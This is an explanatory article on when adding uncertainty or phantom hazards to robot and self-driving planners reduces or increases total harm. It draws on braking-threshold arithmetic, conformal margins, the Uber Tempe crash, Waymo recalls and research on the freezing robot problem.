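# When adding uncertainty to an AI system's model makes it less safe

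## What does it mean to add uncertainty or imagined hazards to a machine's model?

Uncertainty inflation means deliberately giving a machine's model of the world more uncertainty, or more hazards, than the best available estimate supports. Engineers use it in robots, automated cars and other systems that must act on incomplete information, usually in the hope of preventing accidents. A warehouse robot may keep half a metre further from the shelves than its size requires. An automated car may slow down in case an undetected pedestrian is standing behind a parked van. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how good the original estimate was and on the drawbacks of the extra caution.

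### From sensors to brakes

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides automated driving into sensing, planning and acting. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical software as having four stages. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and braking.

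Errors enter at every stage. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) uses the example of two cars meeting at an intersection. The automated car knows its own position only approximately, its sensors cannot detect whether the other driver means to turn, and its forecast of the other car's path becomes less certain the further ahead it looks. Some systems pass these uncertainties to later stages as numbers. For a position, the numbers form a covariance, which gives the size and shape of the uncertainty around the estimate. On a map, this would look like an ellipse around a dot, long in the direction where the estimate is poor. The planner can use the covariances to compute a collision probability for each candidate plan. Many planners then apply a chance constraint, a rule that this probability must stay below a set limit.

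Passing perception's uncertainty on to the planner seems to help. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared two driving pipelines in simulation and found that the one that did this handled complex scenarios better. They also warn that such planners may be sensitive to wrong uncertainty estimates. Designers often add caution by adjusting these estimates.

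### Where the caution goes in

The most direct method is to widen the covariance. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) did this deliberately to a simulated robot in a corridor full of pedestrians. They raised the noise settings for the robot's own position, started each pedestrian's track with five times the standard covariance, and multiplied the forecast covariance by 1.2 at each time step. Applied as written, that multiplier compounds to nearly 1,500 over the forecast's 40 steps. Widening the covariance does not always raise the computed risk, because probability spread thinly enough can fall below the planner's limit, an effect called probability dilution.

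Safety margins are cruder and easier to inspect. Nav2, an open-source navigation package for robots, surrounds each obstacle with a zone in which the penalty for travel decays exponentially with distance. Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* gives a default radius of 0.55 metres for this zone. Part of the zone is necessary because a robot will hit the obstacle if its centre comes closer than its inscribed radius. The rest is somebody's preference for keeping the robot further away, written into the map.

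A phantom hazard is one that the model includes although it has not been observed. The planner in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) accounts for "phantom vehicles" in blocked views. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) simulates a car approaching the crest of a hill, where the road's curve cuts its view from 50 metres to 15. The car aims for 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it needs more than 25 metres to stop from that speed. If the planner must always be able to stop for a stationary car just out of sight, it has to slow to about 11 metres per second, whether or not a car is there.

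Other designers widen the set of models. A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step choice using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes robust MDPs, which replace the single set of transition probabilities with a range of plausible ones. The aim is to find the policy that does best in the worst case.

Finally, a designer can leave the model unchanged and add a fallback, which is what the system does when it is too unsure to continue. A car may stop, while the robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) can ask a person. Its software builds a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and asks the user when several options remain plausible. Raising that probability makes the sets larger and the questions more frequent. Too much caution of any of these kinds can leave a planner stuck even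 when a safe path is open, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

### How much uncertainty is the right amount?

Calling a model's uncertainty inflated requires a standard for how much uncertainty it should contain. The usual standard is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated model assigns a 1% chance of collision, a collision happens about one time in a hundred. When it draws a region meant to contain a vehicle 90% of the time, the vehicle is inside about that often. An overconfident model states less uncertainty than its actual errors warrant, and an underconfident one states more. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) notes that overconfident models can lead to collisions on plans that looked safe, while underconfident ones can fail to complete the task.

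Real systems can report far too little uncertainty. Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026), in *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, start with a robot on a line whose position estimate is always 2 centimetres wrong. If its software outputs a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the uncertainty fits the error. If it outputs 2 millimetres, the true position is ten standard deviations from the estimate, yet the usual accuracy score is the same in both cases. They then tested four position-tracking filters that use lidar (laser ranging) on 67 recorded tracks. The covariances were too small by 2 to 7 orders of magnitude, and regions meant to contain the true position 90% of the time almost never did. In an urban tunnel, one filter reported an uncertainty of centimetres when its error was kilometres. Much of this overconfidence comes from treating the thousands of laser points in a scan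 as independent measurements, although a calibration fault or a drifting map shifts them all together.

The best argument for adding uncertainty or imagined hazards is that models miss things, and their own uncertainty estimates may not reflect this. Sensors miss things too. In February 2024, a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco hit a cyclist who had been hidden behind a delivery truck, one of three such crashes that Nyberg and colleagues list. The other argument is that a collision is far worse than a delay, so designers would rather err towards delay.

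"Inflation" has two meanings here. Rønning and colleagues use it for the factor by which a covariance must grow to match the observed errors. Growth up to that point corrects overconfidence, and only growth beyond it is uncertainty inflation in the sense defined above. A designer without good error data cannot tell where that point is. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) finds that deliberately enlarging a filter's covariance can relieve overconfidence, but that the result depends heavily on the chosen factor, which typically takes extensive tuning. If the covariance ellipse has the wrong shape, a single factor can match the errors on average but will still leave the ellipse too wide in one direction and too narrow in another.

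Caution added to each part of an estimate also compounds unnoticed. In 1986 Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, examined how US agencies estimated cancer risks. They noted that if a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor doubles each one, the result is 32 times too high. The same can happen in driving software when separate teams handle perception, prediction and planning. Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended keeping caution out of the estimate and applying it in the decision. If scientists give a 90% chance to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance to a risk of 1 in 10,000, the figure to use is the weighted average, about 2 in 100,000. That is a fifth of the upper bound but nearly twice the most likely value, so doubt about the model already raises the estimate without any inflation.

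### Total harm and blame

Putting caution into the decision means weighing the harm from both kinds of mistake. Total harm here means the expected harm to everyone affected, including harm caused by braking, stopping or not acting. For a car, the people affected include the motorcyclist behind it and the patient in an ambulance that cannot get past. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that every regulatory step, including inaction, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all of them.

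Engineers often count only the collisions for which the system would be to blame, because a car boxed in on all sides cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore ask that the car never *cause* an accident and that it allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They also ask that it not drive too defensively, since that confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

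A score that counts only at-fault crashes drops that second demand. The at-fault collision rate in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) excludes crashes in which another vehicle hit the tested one from behind. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) follows the rules of the driving benchmark nuPlan, which generally clear the tested car if it was stationary at contact or if another vehicle drove into it from behind. In simulations for *AETHER* (2026), 98% of 200 not-at-fault vehicle collisions were rear-end collisions. Caution did not cause most of those, since the tested car had braked harder than 4 metres per second squared in only 6% of them, and such collisions became much rarer once the surrounding traffic could react instead of replaying recorded movements. But if a car did brake for no reason and another vehicle hit it from behind, that crash would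 also be classed as not at fault and left out of the score.

### One braking decision

Suppose a car detects something that may be a hazard. If it is one and the car drives on, the collision causes 100 units of harm. Braking always prevents the collision but causes 0.5 units of expected harm to others, equivalent to a 1-in-200 chance of an equally bad crash behind the car. The numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters. If the probability of a hazard is *p*, driving on causes 100*p* units of harm on average, so braking is less harmful on average only when *p* is above 0.005.

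Physicians have reasoned this way at least since *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derived probabilities of disease at which to test or treat. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for any yes-or-no decision. In terms of braking, it reads:

threshold = (extra cost of a false alarm) ÷ (extra cost of a false alarm + extra cost of a miss)

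A false alarm has a loss 0.5 higher than correctly driving on, and a miss has a loss 99.5 higher than correctly braking. The threshold is therefore 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 99.5), which is again 0.005.

Now let the car meet 10,000 such situations.

| True probability | Model's estimate | Inflation | Estimate after inflation | Harm without inflation | Harm with inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | tenfold | 0.01 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
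| 0.01 | 0.002 | fivefold | 0.01 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | twofold | 0.004 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | tenfold | 0.1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

In the first row the model is calibrated. Without inflation, the car drives on every time and has ten collisions, for a harm of 1,000. Tenfold inflation lifts the estimate over the threshold, so the car brakes 10,000 times and the harm rises to 5,000. In the second row the model is overconfident. Without inflation, the car drives on and has 100 collisions, and fivefold inflation halves the harm. In both rows the inflated estimate is 0.01 and the car brakes. The rows differ in the actual collision rate, which can't be determined from the inflated estimate.

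The last two rows are less interesting but probably common. In both, the inflation doesn't move the estimate across the threshold, so it changes nothing.

When the true probability of a collision is 0.001, the car brakes 1,000 times for each collision it prevents. That is too often, because preventing one collision is worth only 200 brakings, though this is still enough to make a little needless braking seem worthwhile. The excess can arise without a reckless designer. If three teams each double the estimated risk, the estimate rises from 0.001 to 0.008, and the car brakes every time although nobody chose an eightfold margin.

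Multiplying every estimate by ten has the same effect as dividing the threshold by ten, or setting the loss from a collision at 1,000 instead of 100. A designer who believes a collision is that bad can write the larger loss into the decision, where others can see and dispute it. A designer who is unsure whether the true probability is 0.001 or 0.01 doesn't need to inflate the estimate and can use the average, weighted by how likely each figure is. If the two are equally likely, the average is 0.0055 and the car should brake, but if the lower figure is nine times as likely, the average is 0.0019 and the car should drive on.

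All of this assumes that the planner assigns some penalty to braking. If the penalty is zero, the numerator of Elkan's fraction is zero and so is the threshold, so the best policy is to treat every case as a hazard and brake even when the chance of one is one in a million. A score that counts only at-fault crashes puts the penalty close to zero when the main harm of braking is a crash from behind. A hard safety constraint has the same effect because it makes the penalty for a collision infinite. The planner of Nyberg and colleagues must avoid every hidden, rule-abiding car that its model allows, however unlikely that car is. It penalizes jerky motion and lost speed only when choosing among plans that already meet this constraint, and it has no penalty for endangering the driver behind.

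Better calibration does not fix a planner that has no penalty for braking. Even with the exact probability of 0.001 from the first row, it brakes 10,000 times. It has no at-fault collisions, but it does 5,000 units of harm, where driving on would have done 1,000.

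## When does assuming more danger make a system safer?

In the invented braking example, extra caution reduced harm only where the model had underestimated the chance of a collision. Real models can easily make that mistake about places their sensors can't reach. If a car's map shows nothing behind a parked van, the space may be empty or the sensors may not have covered it, and the planner has to assume one or the other.

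*Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation Unstructured Environments* (Johnson, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) says that planners have traditionally treated unseen space as either entirely occupied or entirely free. Assuming it is occupied produces safe but often overly cautious paths, while assuming it is free produces more aggressive driving that risks collisions with hidden obstacles. Occlusion-aware planning, which accounts for blocked views, is meant to be a compromise between the two.

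### Slowing down for someone who may not be there

A typical occlusion-aware planner first traces the edge of the area the car's sensors cover. Wherever a road user could emerge from behind that edge, it places a phantom hazard, such as a pedestrian at the corner of the van, and assumes a top speed for it. It then works out where the phantom could get to in the next few seconds and picks a speed from which the car can stop short of that area. Once the car has moved far enough forward for its sensors to cover the gap, the planner deletes the phantom if nobody is there.

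The speed comes from the stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

With the hill-crest simulation's delay of 0.2 seconds and braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, a car can travel at no more than about 9 metres per second if it must be able to stop for somebody who appears 10 metres ahead. At 15 metres per second, it would travel 3 metres before the brakes came on and would hit the person at over 12 metres per second, or about 45 kilometres per hour.

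Slowing down in advance adds little time to a trip. Suppose the car slows from 15 to 9 metres per second at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, holds that speed for 10 metres and then speeds up again at the same rate. It loses about 1.6 seconds. If one van in 100,000 hides a person who steps out at the wrong moment, the delays add up to about 45 hours for each collision prevented, which most people would probably accept. If it is one van in 10 million, the total is six months, and it is less obvious that people would accept that.

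Designers also have to limit how fast the phantom moves and how late it can appear, because no speed protects someone who steps out right at the bumper. These limits largely determine how much the car slows. For example, if the phantom can step out when the car is 5 metres away, the car has to slow to about 6 metres per second.

The planner's assumptions about hidden pedestrians should also depend on where the car is. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no safety operator struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, that the child had minor injuries. It was drop-off time, and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A hidden child is a realistic possibility on a street like that, so a planner that allows for one is hardly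 overstating the danger. It would be overstating the danger if it assumed a child was behind every van on an industrial estate at three in the morning.

Simulations suggest that allowing for unseen space can help a great deal. Johnson and colleagues tested an off-road vehicle that maps unfamiliar ground as it drives. Their planner stores a level of uncertainty for the ground it hasn't seen, rather than using phantoms. For each path it considers, it casts imaginary lines of sight to predict how much of that ground the vehicle would see. In one set of off-road tests it succeeded in 84% of runs, against 8% for a planner that ignored the uncertainty. In the other 16% of runs it did not meet the stopping criteria, but none of these failures was a collision. The result is stronger evidence against ignoring uncertainty than for exaggerating it, because a planner that succeeds 8% of the time is a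 weak baseline and the better planner was representing uncertainty that really existed.

Some planners avoid much of the delay by keeping a safe fallback path. Johnson and colleagues describe one, by Tordesillas and colleagues, that plans two paths with the same first stretch. One path favours speed, even through unseen space. The other always leaves room to stop within space the vehicle has already seen. The vehicle can drive the shared stretch and look again, and if the fast path is blocked, it can still stop.

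### Setting the margin from past errors

A designer who has records of past forecast errors can use conformal prediction to calculate a safety margin instead of guessing one. For example, a robot might have forecast 99 times where a person would be one second later, and the designer has measured how far off each forecast was. For a 90% chance of covering the next error, the margin is the 90th smallest of those errors. If the next error comes from the same mix of situations as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the margin is at least 90%. With *n* past errors and a tolerated miss rate of α, the margin is the error ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method also works for bad forecasts, but they produce wide margins.

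*Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) tested this in simulation on a ballbot, a robot that balances on a single ball. A ballbot has to lean before it can accelerate, so it can't dodge at the last moment. Under the planner's acceleration limit, it would need about a second and a half to move 30 centimetres sideways from rest.

The obstacles were discs that turned and changed speed at random. The robot forecast their positions by assuming that each would keep its current velocity, and it replanned every tenth of a second. Vu and Nguyen simulated 200 obstacle tracks and collected 4,000 forecast errors for each step of the 2.5-second forecast to set the margins. The 90% margin was 1.7 centimetres for the present, 18 centimetres for one second ahead and 61 centimetres at the end of the forecast. Vu and Nguyen compared the robot with these margins, the robot without them, and an "oracle" that was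 given the obstacles' exact future positions.

| Planner | Runs with a collision, of 30 | Median closest pass (cm) | Intrusions in one 90-second run | Laps in that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 13.1 | 0 | 1.97 |
| Forecast without margins | 7 | 6.5 | 3 | 1.72 |
| Forecast with margins | 0 | 28.0 | 1 | 1.96 |

In the 30 random runs, the margins eliminated the collisions but made the robot take larger detours. The last two columns show results from an endless course, a closed path with three obstacles wandering across it. Without margins, the robot entered an obstacle three times on this course, by up to 9.4 centimetres. With margins that Vu and Nguyen had recalibrated for the course, it did so once, by 3.7 centimetres for about 0.6 seconds.

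The more cautious robot also got further round the course, almost as far as the oracle, probably because swerving late loses more progress than steering slightly wide from the start. This comparison used a single run for each planner, so the difference in laps could be luck. The 30 random runs are better evidence, but even zero collisions in 30 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 10%.

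One intrusion remained because the 90% applies to each obstacle at each step of the forecast, and there are many chances over a long run for the other 10% to occur. To be 90% sure about all 25 future steps at once, a designer would have to set each step's margin at 99.6%, which would make the margins even wider.

The guarantee also fails when conditions differ from the calibration data. In another test, an obstacle turned sharply across the robot's path. The robot entered the obstacle by 4.1 centimetres without margins and cleared it by 0.8 centimetres with them. When Vu and Nguyen made the turn faster or more sudden, both versions failed, because the calibration data contained nothing like it. Their main tests were easier in this respect than moving among pedestrians would be, because the obstacles followed the same random rules as those used for calibration.

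These margins are large, but they only correct the robot's overconfidence. On new simulated tracks, they contained the true position between 89.3% and 91.0% of the time, very close to the intended rate.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The right-hand column below, calculated from the speeds in that report, gives the steady braking, in metres per second squared, that would have stopped the car before it reached her if braking had begun at each moment listed.

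| Seconds before impact | What the software did | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classed her as a vehicle | 2 |
| 5.2 | Detected her by lidar and classed her as an unknown object | 2 |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | 2 to 4 |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle | 4 |
| 1.5 | Classed her as unknown again, partly in the car's path, and planned to steer round her | 7 |
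| 1.2 | Recognized that it could no longer steer round her, and held back braking for one second | 8 |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down | 46 |

The one-second delay, which Uber's engineers called action suppression, was deliberate. Their system was prone to false alarms, and they didn't want the car to brake hard or swerve for hazards that weren't there. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The operator was looking at a phone, which the Safety Board named as the probable cause of the crash. The Board also faulted Uber's safety management and its oversight of operators. The car was still going 39 miles per hour, about 17 metres per second, just before it hit the pedestrian.

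Even without the delay, the car would not have stopped in time, because the software was allowed to brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and needed more than 8 by the time it recognized the emergency. It had a better opportunity earlier, since it first detected the pedestrian over five seconds before impact. But it repeatedly changed how it classified her, and each time it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. It therefore predicted that she would stay still or move along the neighbouring lane, although her earlier positions showed her crossing. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

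If the car had assumed that any unidentified object near the road might cross, it could have started slowing down about 100 metres away, at 2 metres per second squared. That is ordinary braking, and a false alarm would have delayed the trip by a few seconds. Uber's engineers were right that false alarms were a problem, but they dealt with them at the last stage, where needless braking or a failure to brake would do the most harm.

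Uber later dropped action suppression. When it simulated the crash with its new software, the car recognized the pedestrian at about 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber was testing its own software, so this result deserves some scepticism, but Volvo, which built the car, got a similar result with much simpler equipment. Uber had switched off Volvo's standard emergency braking while its own system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17.

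### Waymo and the closed lanes

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones, and it slowed a car whenever it detected that the car *might* be in one.

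The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had coned off. The next day, another tried to overtake highway patrol cars during a "traffic break", in which police weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass.

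California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and announced the ban on 17 November (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). By then Waymo had also paused freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, which appear to cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a permanent fix (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

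Boldness only partly explains the May incidents, which Waymo attributed to a failure to recognize the construction zone, to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or to both. To the extent that the second explanation is right, the cars entered the closed lanes because of caution about other hazards. More caution about every hazard would not have fixed that, and the June update had to raise the priority of construction zones over other dangers. The rule about slowing down is a good example of early caution with little downside, but it only works if the software detects signs of a possible construction zone.

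The other November recall is a clearer case for assuming more danger. It covers intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it came after a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. The software most likely dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, much as Uber's software dropped an object's track when it changed the object's label. Assuming that the officer was still there and still signalling "stop" would probably have delayed the car by a few seconds. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

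Keeping every car off the freeway is a much broader precaution. It treats all freeways as too dangerous because some lanes are closed. Waymo can do this because most of its trips have another route. But those routes have intersections and pedestrians, so the effect on total harm also depends on how often the cars crash there.

### Why the same margin can fail elsewhere

In the ballbot experiment, the value of conformal margins depended on how good the robot's forecasts already were. The oracle had no margins and no collisions in 30 runs. Adding 61 centimetres to its forecasts could hardly have made it safer in those runs and would have sent it on longer detours. The margins helped the other robot because its forecasts were poor, and Vu and Nguyen point out that a better predictor would shrink the margins automatically.

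The robot also needed room to swing wide and still reach its goal, and it had open floor around it. Even so, at about 5% of its planning steps it couldn't satisfy all of its constraints, mostly because the margins widen with each step into the future and can grow faster than the robot can move away. Vu and Nguyen had made the constraints soft, so the planner could break one at a heavy penalty, and if the calculation failed altogether, the robot kept following its previous plan. They found that with hard constraints, the planner would have failed to produce a new plan at 3 to 6% of steps, or between 7 and 14 times in a 24-second run.

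## Why does a robot freeze when its predictions grow more uncertain?

If every path comes too close to somewhere a person might be, a planner with hard constraints stops the robot or sends it on a long detour, even while people walk through the same space without difficulty. This behaviour is called the freezing robot problem, and Trautman and Krause offered an explanation of it in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). Trautman's Caltech doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), sets out the argument at length and tests it on a robot in a cafeteria.

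### How the free space disappears

A simple way to predict where people will walk is to assume that they keep their current velocity. Any error in the measured velocity then becomes a growing error in position. If σₚ is the standard deviation of the measured position and σᵥ that of the velocity, the predicted position after *t* seconds has a standard deviation of

√(σₚ² + (σᵥ × *t*)²)

If σₚ is 0.1 metres and σᵥ is 0.3 metres per second in each direction, the standard deviation is about 0.3 metres after one second, 0.9 metres after three and 1.5 metres after five. Real forecasts usually add more uncertainty in case the person turns or speeds up.

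A circle with a radius of two standard deviations contains the person about 86% of the time. Three seconds ahead, that circle covers about 10 square metres. Trautman's robot had to cross a floor of 20 square metres that could have nearly 20 people on it at lunchtime. Each person will be in one small part of their circle, but a cautious planner keeps the robot out of all of it. Once enough circles overlap, no path is left. Uncertainty inflation makes this happen sooner, because doubling the standard deviation makes each circle four times as large.

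### Why better predictions are not enough

Researchers have tried to prevent freezing by reducing the uncertainty in the robot's predictions. Some built more detailed models of how people walk. Du Toit and Burdick instead held the forecast covariance down to the size of the measurement noise, reasoning that the robot would keep replanning anyway. This is the opposite of uncertainty inflation, and Trautman agrees that it works if the crowd is sparse enough.

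His argument against relying on more precise forecasts starts with a planner that has a perfect forecast of where everyone will walk. The planner scores each path by its length plus a penalty for any collision, and picks the path with the lowest score. As more people enter the same floor, their future tracks fill more of it, so the lowest available score rises, and eventually every path runs into somebody. The robot then freezes even though its forecast is perfect. Better forecasts raise the crowd density at which freezing starts, but they don't remove the problem.

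Even a few people can cause the problem. If they walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner with near-perfect forecasts sends it all the way round them, whereas human walkers often go straight through. Trautman shows a recorded example in which a group walking abreast spread out as somebody came the other way. The path through opened only when the group made room for that person, so no forecast that left the person out could have included it.

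An example with invented numbers separates the two causes of freezing. Two pedestrians walk towards a robot in a corridor, one on either side of its line of travel, and the robot has no room to go round them. It hits a pedestrian if their centres come within 55 centimetres. Its planner rejects any path with a computed collision probability above 5%. The first column gives each pedestrian's predicted distance from the robot's line of travel when they pass the robot.

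| Predicted distance from the line | Standard deviation | Computed collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.1 m | under 0.001% |
| 1 m | 0.3 m | 13% |
| 1 m | 0.5 m | 33% |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 81% |

In the first three rows, the predicted gap is wide enough for the robot, and only the uncertainty determines whether it moves. In the last two, the pedestrians have moved closer together, leaving 1 metre between their centres. That is 10 centimetres less than the robot needs, so it would reject the path even with a perfect forecast.

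The uncertain forecast in the last row gives a lower risk than the perfect one, which is a mild case of probability dilution. Uncertainty can therefore make the best path look safer, although Trautman writes that it can only make that path look worse. His claim does hold on average if the forecasts are calibrated, because a planner with more information can always choose at least as well. His main conclusion doesn't depend on this claim, since the robot freezes even with no uncertainty.

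### Predicting the robot and the people together

All the forecasts so far predict people's movements as if the robot weren't there. Trautman instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everybody's paths together, with each making some room for the others. He rejects the simpler assumption that everyone gives way to whatever path the robot takes, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

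The model's name is interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case paths across a floor, and Trautman fitted his to recordings of people walking. Let *f*ᵣ be the robot's path, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ the people's paths and *z* the observations so far. Then

p(*f*ᵣ, *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ | *z*) = (1/*Z*) × ψ × p(*f*ᵣ | *z*ᵣ) × p(*f*₁ | *z*₁) × … × p(*f*ₙ | *z*ₙ)

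The terms after ψ are the ordinary separate predictions, and *Z* only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The interaction is all in ψ. It is a product with one factor for every pair, robot included, at every moment of the forecast:

1 − α × exp(−*d*² ÷ 2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how much room they keep, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. Trautman set α between 0.9 and 0.99. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same spot, 0.4 if they are *h* apart, and almost 1 if they are three times *h* apart. Combinations of paths that bring two of them close together therefore become very unlikely.

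The planner draws random paths for everyone, including the robot, from the separate predictions, then combines them and weights each combination by ψ. It picks the most probable combination and moves the robot one step along its path in that combination. It repeats the calculation with new measurements about ten times a second.

In the last row of the corridor example, suppose α is 0.99, *h* is 0.5 metres, the robot stays on its line, and the pedestrians don't affect each other. The most probable outcome then has each pedestrian about 67 centimetres from the line instead of 50, so the robot gets through with 12 centimetres to spare on either side. The separate forecast, based on the same information about the pedestrians, gave an 81% chance of a collision.

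### The Caltech cafeteria

Trautman first tried the planner on ten scenes from a recording of pedestrians in Zurich, giving it the same start and goal as a real person in each. It took nearly the same paths as those people, while a planner that predicted everyone separately usually went around the outside of the crowd. But people in a recording can't react to a robot, so he moved the tests to one of Caltech's dining halls.

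The robot had to travel 6 metres across the floor between the buffet and the pizza station at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the cooperative planners considered the five most likely to collide with the robot. Trautman collected 488 runs over about three months, using four planners and a group of human drivers. Crowd density reached about one person per square metre, which is roughly shoulder to shoulder.

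Trautman followed a few metres behind the robot and stopped it when a collision looked imminent. He counted those runs as unsafe. The table's last column, calculated from his counts at each crowd density, estimates how each planner would have done in the same mix of densities as the non-cooperative planner.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
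| Interacting Gaussian processes | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Same, with several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman concludes that the non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. But the non-cooperative planner happened to meet denser crowds, and adjusting for density suggests that it was unsafe closer to twice as often. That difference is still large, though the adjusted figures are rough because some density groups contain only a handful of runs.

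When the non-cooperative planner found no way through the crowd, it tended to send the robot along the walls rather than stopping it, and the robot's steering wasn't precise enough to keep it from hitting them. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. Trautman's definition of freezing includes manoeuvres like this, which can be more dangerous than stopping.

This planner also used only the most likely path for each person and ignored the spread around it, so wide uncertainty can't explain its failures. That supports Trautman's claim that uncertainty isn't the main cause of freezing in dense crowds. So does the comparison between the first two rows, where the simpler cooperative planner did better than the non-cooperative one despite having cruder forecasts of individual people. However, the experiment can't show how much worse the non-cooperative planner would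 have done with its uncertainty inflated.

The fourth planner came closer to freezing in the everyday sense of standing still. It moved the robot along a straight line and chose only the speed, picking the fastest one with a computed collision probability of at most 30%. In dense crowds it hardly moved until people were out of the way, and it completed no runs at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre.

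Cooperation also had limits, and above 0.8 people per square metre all the planners in the table failed consistently. The thesis reports that the best planner performed comparably with human drivers at densities near 1 person per square metre, but the journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), gives the density as 0.8, which fits the safety results better. Trautman also judged every run himself, knowing which planner was driving, and he acknowledges that his presence near the robot probably affected how people behaved. An independent observer who didn't know which planner was driving would have made the results more convincing.

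### What if people do not make room?

A planner that assumes people will step aside may drive into somebody who is looking at a phone. Trautman replies that the model only starts with this assumption, and that observations gradually override it. In the corridor example, if the pedestrians come closer without moving over, the forecast of where each is heading becomes more precise. Once its standard deviation has fallen from 30 centimetres to 10, the most probable outcome puts each pedestrian only 53 centimetres from the robot's line. The robot needs 55, so it has to stop.

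This works if the robot still has time to stop. At 0.3 metres per second, the cafeteria robot could halt almost instantly. A delivery vehicle at ten times that speed would have to start braking much earlier, quite possibly while the model still predicted that the pedestrians would move. The model's initial assumption about cooperation therefore matters much more for a fast machine.

Some evidence suggests that the danger is real. Trautman also tried reciprocal velocity obstacles, a method in which every robot assumes that the others follow the same avoidance rule. It works well among robots, but in the dining hall it was unsafe even with a single pedestrian, partly because the tracking was noisy and partly because people don't choose their velocities by the rule.

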